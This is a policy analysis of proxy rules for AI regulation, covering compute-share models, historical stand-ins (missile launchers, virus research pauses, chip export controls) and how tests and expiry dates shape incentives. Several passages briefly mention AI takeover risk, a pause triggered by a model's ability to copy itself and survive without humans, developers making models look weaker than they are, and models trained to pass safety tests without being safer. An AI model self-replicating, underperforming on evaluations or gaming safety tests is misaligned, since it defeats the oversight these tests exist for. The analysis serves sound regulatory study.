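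In Gan's model, an early pause helps slightly even when safety research is useless. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the company spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels of capability. Gan assumes that a fast rise in capability is no more dangerous in total than a slow one. People who worry about a sudden jump after a pause believe a fast rise is more dangerous, and if they are right, this effect could be harmful instead of helpful.

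A regulator that mainly fears losing its lead should prefer fixed shares, because they let it know the delay in advance. Fixed shares are also easier to enforce than a ceiling on a risk that nobody can yet measure accurately.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

Giving safety research more compute leaves less for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's companion paper, models a company that initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. The government lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, the safety share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

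Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk further, to 51%. Most of the danger is still ahead at that stage, and customers lose less because the models and the supply of compute are still modest. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

Taking the compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. At the 14.8% share, shifting a little more compute from research removes about 25% more hazard than shifting the same amount from customers. But it also delays the end of the development period, when the compute used for capability research would become available to customers.

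The better source of compute therefore depends on how much customers could use once development ends. If they could use more than 63.5% of all compute, customers should give up compute now. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. Equivalently, capability research is the better source if finishing development would raise the value of customer services by less than 34%.

At this level of sacrifice, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point, provided the safety work is well timed. The choice of source matters more if the government asks customers to lose more. If they could lose 34.5% of the value, cutting capability research would sacrifice less value, however much compute customers could eventually use.

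The answer also changes when capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, because taking a little from such a large share causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That is some evidence for taking compute from capability research, although the figure also includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models.

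Gan finds that a government loses little by setting the shares before it knows how productive safety research is, except when safety work also makes models more capable. In one case, not knowing this in advance raises risk by up to 5.9 percentage points. This supports the rule in Dean and Larsen's plan that a job that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work.

### Judgments behind the numbers

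The 18 months, the 75% risk, the 12 months of permitted delay and the three companies are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Both papers also depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured and which also comes from a judgment. The Project thought that the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors enforced a limit on it. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it that a month of safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

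Gan assumes the starting shares of compute, the tenfold increase in research speed, and the value of customer services. A different but reasonable value for customer services can reverse the conclusion about who should give up compute.

Some conclusions hold when these inputs change. Using other forecasters' estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, which are 25% or lower, reduces the hazard and the matching ceiling together, so the minimum productivities stay at 57% and 69%. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, these minimums fall to 50% and 59%, but the loss from the 12-month plan rises from 13% to 43% of five years of services. The plan is more sensitive to whether early lessons apply to later models. If half of the knowledge is lost along the way, it works only if safety research is at least about 107% as productive as assumed, so it fails at the assumed level.

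If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the model no longer supports most of these slowdowns, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Below about 16% of the assumed productivity, taking compute from capability research reduces the hazard less than taking it from customers, because the extra time adds more danger than the knowledge gained removes. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares make a catastrophe more likely.

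Gan's deadline requires companies to finish developing the final model however badly safety research goes, while the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can stop development permanently if the evidence is bad enough. If safety research doesn't work, the main value of a slowdown is the chance to find that out while stopping is still possible.

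## What happened when stand-in rules were used: missiles, virus research and chip exports

Formal models rest on assumptions about how people will respond to a restriction. Three stand-in rules have lasted long enough to show how people did respond: a limit on missile launchers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1972, a pause in US funding for certain virus experiments from 2014 to 2017, and US controls on AI chip exports that began in 2022.

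### Counting missile launchers

By the late 1960s each superpower wanted to limit how many nuclear warheads the other could deliver by missile. A cap on warheads would have been the direct tool, but a missile can carry several under its nose cone, where a satellite can't count them, and the Soviet Union wouldn't admit inspectors. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a lot of research therefore went into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

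Satellites could see launchers, meaning the silos for land-based missiles and the submarines that carried the rest. The Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) limited these launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. Submarine launch tubes could rise from 656 to 710 on the American side and from 740 to 950 on the Soviet side, but only if the country dismantled older launchers in exchange.

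Article IV of the agreement (text published by the Federation of American Scientists) let both countries modernise and replace their missiles, so a country could swap a single-warhead missile for one with ten warheads and stay within the limit. Missiles whose warheads can each hit a different target are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles).

The table multiplies the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads that type normally carried. It counts a cluster of warheads aimed at one target as a single warhead.

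| Force | Launchers before MIRVs | Warheads before MIRVs | Launchers after | Warheads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based (late 1970s) | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | About 2,150 |
| US submarines (late 1970s) | 656 | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Soviet land-based (mid-1980s) | 1,618 | 1,618 | 1,398 | About 6,400 |

American missile warheads more than quadrupled, from 1,710 to about 7,300, without a single extra launcher.

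The limit on launchers doesn't explain why the United States put more warheads on each missile, although such a limit does give a country a reason to do so. The first American MIRVs entered service in 1970, two years before the agreement. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), an American briefing paper from the month of the signing, records that the country had no plans for more land-based launchers and that its only active submarine missile programme was fitting MIRVs to the Poseidon missile. The United States never used the 54 extra submarine tubes it was allowed. Since the limit didn't block anything the United States wanted to build, it can't have pushed the country into building something else.

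The limit probably constrained the Soviet Union. The same notes put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. With 12 or 16 tubes on each, that pace would have added roughly 480 to 720 tubes in five years, but the agreement allowed only 210. The notes are an argument for the agreement, so they may overstate what it prevented, and they also include the concession that the Soviets may never have intended to build more land-based missiles. Soviet engineers were already developing missiles with MIRVs in 1972, and putting several warheads on one missile cost less than building several missiles. The limit may have led the Soviets to fit more warheads than they otherwise would have, but other factors explain most of the growth in warheads.

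The proxy's main fault was that it didn't cover MIRVs, the part of the arms race that was already speeding up. A ban on flight tests would have been a better proxy, because countries have to flight-test MIRVs and the other side's radars can watch the tests. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union rejected each other's proposals for a MIRV ban. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to accept inspectors, and the Soviet proposal banned production but not testing.

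Negotiators then took years to agree on rules that dealt more directly with warheads. In 1974 the two leaders agreed to cap missiles with MIRVs at 1,320, but a note with the November 1975 draft treaty, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, lists checking for MIRVs as unresolved. The SALT II treaty of 1979 solved this with another stand-in, counting every missile of a type that had ever been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these agreements to let inspectors look at the warheads on selected missiles.

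### Pausing virus experiments

Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two research groups made headlines in 2012 by enabling the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers stopped such work for about a year. Experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible are one kind of *gain-of-function* research. They can help scientists recognise dangerous strains early, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

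The direct tool here would have been a way to estimate the risk and benefit of each proposed study. Nobody had an accepted method. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House and the US health department announced a pause on October 17, 2014. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives its purpose as allowing time to assess the risks and benefits. (NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main federal funder of medical research.)

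The pause used a two-part proxy, covering experiments that involved influenza, SARS or MERS viruses and were likely to make the virus more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government released no new money for such experiments. For work already under way, HHS, the health department, stopped projects under contract and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily.

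The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines, and stopping that work during a MERS outbreak would have been hard to justify. Officials chose which projects to exempt without a general method for measuring risk, because with only 21 projects they could read the details of each.

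The proxy also depended on predicting whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. In 2016 NIH staff asked the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance whether its planned experiments on bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. The staff accepted EcoHealth's argument that the new viruses were unlikely to become more dangerous, on condition that it stop if any grew more than ten times as well as the original. A researcher who wants to do an experiment isn't the ideal person to predict its danger, but often nobody else knows enough to do so.

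Little is known about how many researchers avoided the pause. It covered only federal money, so a laboratory with private or foreign funding could continue. It's also impossible to say whether the pause prevented an accident, since 11 stopped projects over three years are far too few to show a change in the rate of such rare events.

The government used the pause to study the risks and benefits of the research. It commissioned a long analysis from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which found too little data on human error in laboratories to calculate the absolute probability of an accident but could still compare experiments with each other. In 2016, an advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight.

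In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a review system. Funding agencies would refer proposals likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens to a committee in the health department, which would weigh each study's risks and benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explains that the pause was meant to last until the government adopted a new policy.

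The new tool was still weak. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. Agencies decided which proposals to refer, so the committee never reviewed experiments they didn't consider dangerous. In 2023 government auditors criticised the lack of a clear standard for these referrals.

In May 2025 an executive order brought back a blunter rule. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) tells researchers that the agency is ending or suspending "dangerous" gain-of-function work. Staff at its infectious disease institute drew up a list of projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. According to the NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, a senior official called this inappropriate and ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The government's leaders didn't trust the judgement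 of the staff who could assess individual studies.

### Controlling chips instead of their uses

The American government wants to keep China from using advanced AI against the United States, especially for military purposes. A direct tool would control what Chinese companies do with AI chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the export controls target AI by restricting chips. Ansari points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip and for what, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities.

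The first rule, in October 2022, used a chip's performance as the proxy, including how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections that it could legally sell to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed from its test, which brought the H800 under the controls.

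Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Trade records suggest that one smuggling route runs through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

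A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, which was generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

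Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets developers use American models to get around the controls without extra chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

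American policy also changed direction several times. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce a worldwide licensing system it had inherited. Quartz (2026) reports that this left a gap that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have used to buy restricted chips. In January 2026 the government began reviewing licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that the buyer wouldn't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This condition is closer to a direct tool because it covers use, but it relies on the buyer's promise.

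### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop the renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips are for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US.

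"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running for ten weeks at 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s could perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's compute threshold.

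A Chinese company might now rent smaller amounts of computing power from many data centres. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so this would help more with serving customers than with training a large model. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This exemption makes the rule less blunt, but someone has to check that the chips rented under it are really used for recommendations.

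Officials are also interested in chips whose location can be verified. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University, discusses how much this would improve enforcement. It could help catch smugglers, but a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing or for whom.

### Have the chip controls worked?

The best evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers comes from the developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the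 release into 2027.

These reports rest on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off. The rule was only days old, so it can't yet have caused Z.AI's delay. If the source is right, the delay is stronger evidence about distillation than about chips. Moonshot had already stopped taking new subscribers in July. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of computing power and surging demand, which suggests chips were scarce even while renting was legal.

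Even under the controls, Chinese models have kept getting closer to American ones, as AISI's hacking tests showed. The gap might have narrowed faster without them, so this doesn't prove that the controls failed. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, developers can partly make up for restricted chips by training on American models' answers. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires chips.

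*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that chip export controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's success with H800s is consistent with this. But Chinese engineers would have had good reason to be efficient without the controls, and the same methods with more chips would probably have produced better models.

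A more serious objection is that the controls lead China to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the ratio of computing power the United States would have to that of Chinese firms in 2030.

| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent from US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
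| Enforce the controls strictly | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement widens the gap in both columns. But if it also causes Chinese chipmaking to grow quickly, the gap in 2030 is five times under either policy, and the United States would have given up the sales without gaining a larger lead by then. It would still have a much larger lead in the meantime, about 12 times in 2027 under strict enforcement compared with 7 under the looser policy. Whether that temporary lead is worth the lost sales depends on how much the next few years matter. Rhodium Group finds the same disagreement behind the whole debate. One side expects self-improving AI to give the leader a decisive advantage soon, while the other expects ordinary progress.

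### How the three rules compare

| | SALT I | Virus research pause | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool | Cap on warheads | Risk estimate for each study | Control over what chips compute |
| Proxy | Launchers | Type of virus and expected result | Chip performance, then also the customer's headquarters |
| Substitution | More warheads per missile, mostly planned already | Little known | Slower chips, smuggling, renting, distillation |
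| Duration | Five years, though both sides kept to the limits for longer | Three years and two months | Four years so far |
| Direct tool built? | Yes, after 19 years | Partly, after three years | No |

Launchers and chips are each only one part of what the government feared. A country can get more destruction from each launcher, and a developer can get more ability from each chip or find it elsewhere. The virus rule was harder to get around because it described the dangerous result, whatever method the researcher used. Compute thresholds resemble the launcher and chip rules, and they lose effectiveness in much the same way.

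The virus pause also had advantages that an AI regulator may not have. The government was paying for the research, so it could stop the work without having to track down who was doing it. There were few projects, and no rival was racing to finish them first. The pause may have ended quickly more because of these advantages than because of how officials wrote it.

Direct tools became available once the specific obstacle to each was removed. Inspectors could have counted warheads in 1972, but the Soviet Union refused for political reasons. For viruses, the obstacle was partly technical, and the government funded research into the missing method while the pause was in force. Controlling how chips are used faces both kinds of obstacle, because nobody has a secure way to see what a chip in another country is computing, and China would have to agree to the monitoring.

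Governments can also withdraw their political consent. The inspections that replaced launcher counting continued under later treaties until 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them. Russia then refused to resume them, and the last of those treaties expired in February 2026.

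## Replacing a crude rule with a better tool

Better tools replaced the crude rules on missiles and viruses only after someone removed the obstacle. The design of a crude rule affects whether anyone tries to do this. A developer has a reason to pay for better tests if showing that its model is safe would exempt it from a restriction, but not if the restriction applies whatever the tests show.

Some companies may profit from keeping the crude rule. A firm with older models on the market faces less competition while the rule holds back new ones, and consultants who help developers comply would lose work if it ended. Both have more reason to lobby than customers, who would each gain only a little if the rule were replaced.

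### When a developer would pay for a test

Suppose a restriction will keep a model off the market for five years and cost its developer $200 million a year in profit. The developer could fund a one-year research project with a 30% chance of producing a test that the regulator accepts. It thinks its model has an 80% chance of passing. The project therefore has a 24% chance of freeing the model for the last four years, and the developer should pay at most

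0.3 × 0.8 × 4 × $200 million = $192 million

| Rule | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|
| Five-year restriction, lifted for models that pass | $192 million |
| Same restriction with no exit | Nothing |
| Restriction with an exit that expires after 18 months anyway | $24 million |
| Five-year reporting duty costing $2 million a year, lifted for models that pass | $1.9 million |

A light rule does less damage to harmless models, but it also gives developers less reason to fund a test. An early expiry date weakens that incentive too, because developers can wait for the rule to lapse. If a developer could get under a compute threshold by spending $50 million on more efficient training, it would probably do that instead of funding a test.

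Even a strict rule with an exit won't raise enough money for a test if most of the benefit goes to other people. In the 200-model example, a perfect test of the 40 large models is worth 32. Suppose a different company makes each model and keeps a quarter of the benefit if the model is harmless. Each model has an 80% chance of being harmless, so its developer would pay up to 0.2, and all 40 together would pay up to 8. A test that cost 20 would be well worth building, but the developers wouldn't fund it even if they split the cost.

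### A presumption that developers can rebut

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and so poses a systemic risk. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets developers dispute this. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and can attach arguments that it is an exception. The Commission rejects arguments without enough support.

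The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while officials consider the case. Developers can submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished. Developers who succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

But the guidelines exempt developers for showing that a model is weak, not for showing that safeguards keep a powerful model under control. This is sensible while nobody can verify the safeguards, but it means the exemption encourages the use of capability tests, which already exist, and does little to encourage work on the missing alignment test. The incentive is also modest, because an exempt developer avoids extra duties rather than a ban.

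If the Commission itself has designated a model as a systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", and a result from a newly invented test could presumably count.

### Expiry dates

In September 2026, California banned toys containing companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with the user. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* cites findings that such toys talked in depth about sex and told children where to find knives and matches. Padilla wanted four years to write proper safety standards.

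The law's text, in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), bans these toys for children under 16 until January 1, 2031. It doesn't exempt toys that their makers can show to be safe, and the section containing the ban doesn't tell anyone to write the standards. So a toymaker can't return to the market early by funding a test, although the industry has some reason to have one ready by 2031 in case legislators want to extend the ban.

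The Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposed the bill, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the ban "simply postpones" the safety concerns. That is a fair criticism of this design. The ban's expiry in 2031 forces legislators to decide again, but they won't know any more by then unless somebody does the research.

An expiry date can also end protection too early. Suppose the 200 models in the example are one year's releases. If the compute threshold lapses a year before a perfect test is ready, society loses the 128 units the threshold would have gained. If it stays a year after the test arrives, society loses only 32, from harmless models the test would have freed. With these numbers, the rule should continue until the test exists. But if a dangerous model does only 5 units of harm instead of 20, lapsing a year early loses 8 and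 staying a year too long still loses 32, so it is better to risk ending the rule too early.

The seven-year limit on the testing programme in the U.S. Senate's Hawley–Blumenthal bill is better designed, because the bill requires the Energy Department to update its plan for a permanent system every year. Congress would therefore have fresh evidence when deciding whether to renew the programme. But protection would lapse if Congress failed to agree. The bill also ends the programme without repealing the ban on releasing large models outside it. A court would probably treat both as over, but legislators should settle this in the bill.

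### Thresholds that an agency can change

The power to update a threshold keeps a stand-in rule useful for longer and can also help replace it. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the compute figure, so it could gradually shift the rule from compute to measured capability without a new law. The American bill is much more rigid, because the energy secretary could only propose a new definition to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

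Regulators who have the power to update a rule won't necessarily use it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, based on an internal note, that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year, though the threshold is only a proxy, and gave a lower priority to the better tool, the criteria for systemic risk.

Frequent changes to the threshold make it harder for companies to plan, and Bertuzzi sees the threshold as an early test of whether adaptable rules can also be predictable. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP can't be sure which duties will apply when the run finishes. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by changing the threshold only on fixed dates,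 and only for training that starts afterwards.

Postponing rules can do more damage than updating them. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly delayed the requirements instead of fixing them. Companies that prepared early for the original dates gained little, so they learn to wait. In the $192 million example, if the developer sees a 50% chance that legislators will drop the restriction after a year, it will pay only $96 million for the test.

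### Pauses with conditions for starting and stopping

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing is a form of *conditional pause*, which some supporters of slowing AI proposed in 2023 as an alternative to a blanket ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In one version, a developer would stop when its model could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The developer would resume once it had enough evidence that the danger wouldn't arise.

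This kind of pause starts later than an unconditional one, so safety researchers have stronger models to study. It should also be easier to pass, because nobody has to give up work they are already doing, and most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Its supporters conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game.

A capability test can trigger the pause, but ending it safely requires a different test, with evidence that a capable model won't cause harm, which is much harder to get. If the law requires only "sufficient" evidence without defining it, the pause could last indefinitely, or end when officials lose patience. Before the pause, a developer has reason to make its model look weaker than it is, but once the pause begins, it has reason to fund the missing test needed to end it.

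### Public money for the missing test

Since developers would pay for only part of a test's value, governments have a reason to pay for the rest, as the US government did when it funded risk analysis during the virus pause. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has done some of this work for AI. The JRC (2025) says it ran a worldwide pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop practical ways to tell when a model might pose systemic risks. The results informed the Commission's guidelines and include six reports, one of them on compute thresholds.

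A method for classifying models is useful, but it is still far from a test of whether a model is safe. Researchers also need access to the models to build such a test, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department that access.

### Limits on actions and standards for outcomes

Even with better tests, a government has to decide whether to keep limiting what developers do or to judge them by the results. *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares these approaches in a model where a government regulates someone who is better informed but wants to go too far.

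The main example is a central bank that favours slightly too much inflation. The bank receives imperfect private information about a coming economic shock, then chooses how much to stimulate the economy. Inflation equals the bank's action minus the shock. The government sees the action and the outcome but never learns what the bank knew. It can't pay the bank to behave well, and can only threaten a punishment that would hurt both of them.

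With a limit on actions, the bank goes exactly as far as the limit allows. The government never has to punish it, but the bank can't use its information. A standard for outcomes lets the bank adjust its action to what it knows, but bad luck sometimes pushes inflation above the permitted level, and the punishment then hurts both sides.

If the bank can predict the shock perfectly, it meets the standard every time and the outcome rule is ideal. If it has no information about the shock, the outcome rule only adds punishments. Halac and Yared prove that the outcome rule is better only when the bank's information is more precise than a single cutoff between these extremes. The cutoff is higher if the bank is more biased, and lower if the punishment is harsher, because a harsh punishment can deter the bank even if it is rarely imposed.

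Solving their equations for three cases shows roughly how good the information must be. The table gives the bias in standard deviations of the shock, and the punishment as a multiple of the average loss under the best limit on actions.

| Bias | Punishment | Share of the variation in the shock that the bank must be able to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 79% |
| 2 | 40 | 76% |
| 3 | 40 | 87% |

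For AI, the action could be training compute, and the shock could be how much compute a developer can use safely. Developers probably can't predict close to 79% of the variation in catastrophic risk, given how unsure METR and Anthropic's researchers were about what their evidence meant. This favours a compute limit over liability alone. Better tests would strengthen the case for rules on outcomes by giving developers better information, even if regulators learned nothing directly.

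### A compute limit that a passed test relaxes

The best rule in Halac and Yared's model combines both approaches. Below a soft limit, the regulated party can do as it likes. Between the soft limit and a higher hard limit, it avoids punishment only if the outcome meets a standard. Above the hard limit, it faces punishment whatever the outcome.

An AI law on this pattern might leave models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP alone, allow those between 10^25 and 10^26 if they pass a safety test, and forbid anything larger. As tests improved, the government could raise the 10^26 limit.

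The analogy is loose in several places:

- Halac and Yared's outcome is what actually happened, whereas a safety test is a forecast. A developer can train a model to pass the test without making it safer.
- The punishment has to be severe enough to deter, which may be impossible with a judgment-proof developer.
- The government in the model sees the action exactly, but AI regulators mostly rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.
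- A given action always has the same effect in the model, while better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same compute.

One difference is that a fine hurts the developer much more than the public, and Halac and Yared find that punishments of this kind make outcome rules more attractive. Overall, though, the theorem supports the general shape of such a law better than it supports any particular numbers.

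### Weak tests and lobbying

An exit gives developers a reason to fund tests, but not necessarily accurate ones. In the earlier calculation, a developer would pay $192 million for a project whose test its model had an 80% chance of passing. It would pay $240 million for a test that every model would pass. A developer that privately gave its model only a 20% chance of passing an accurate test would pay $48 million for that test, but still $240 million for the one every model would pass. The developers with the most dangerous models therefore have the most to gain from weakening the test.

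The regulator should set the required accuracy before anyone knows which models will pass. In the 200-model example, even a test that never flags a harmless model would have to catch more than 80% of the dangerous large ones before the regulator could safely allow the release of those that pass. Developers could still fund the research through a levy, with a public body choosing the researchers and holding back some of the test questions.

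Companies will also lobby for exemptions that don't depend on a test. An exemption for a named category, such as the one for recommendation systems in the American chip rule, frees some harmless work immediately but doesn't help anyone judge the models that are still restricted. If a developer wins an exemption with a new test and has to publish the method, other developers can use the test and critics can look for its flaws.

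Ruling out exemptions wouldn't stop the lobbying either. Developers that can't get a safe model exempted would still have strong reason to campaign for repeal of the whole rule, and repeal would lift the restrictions on dangerous models too.
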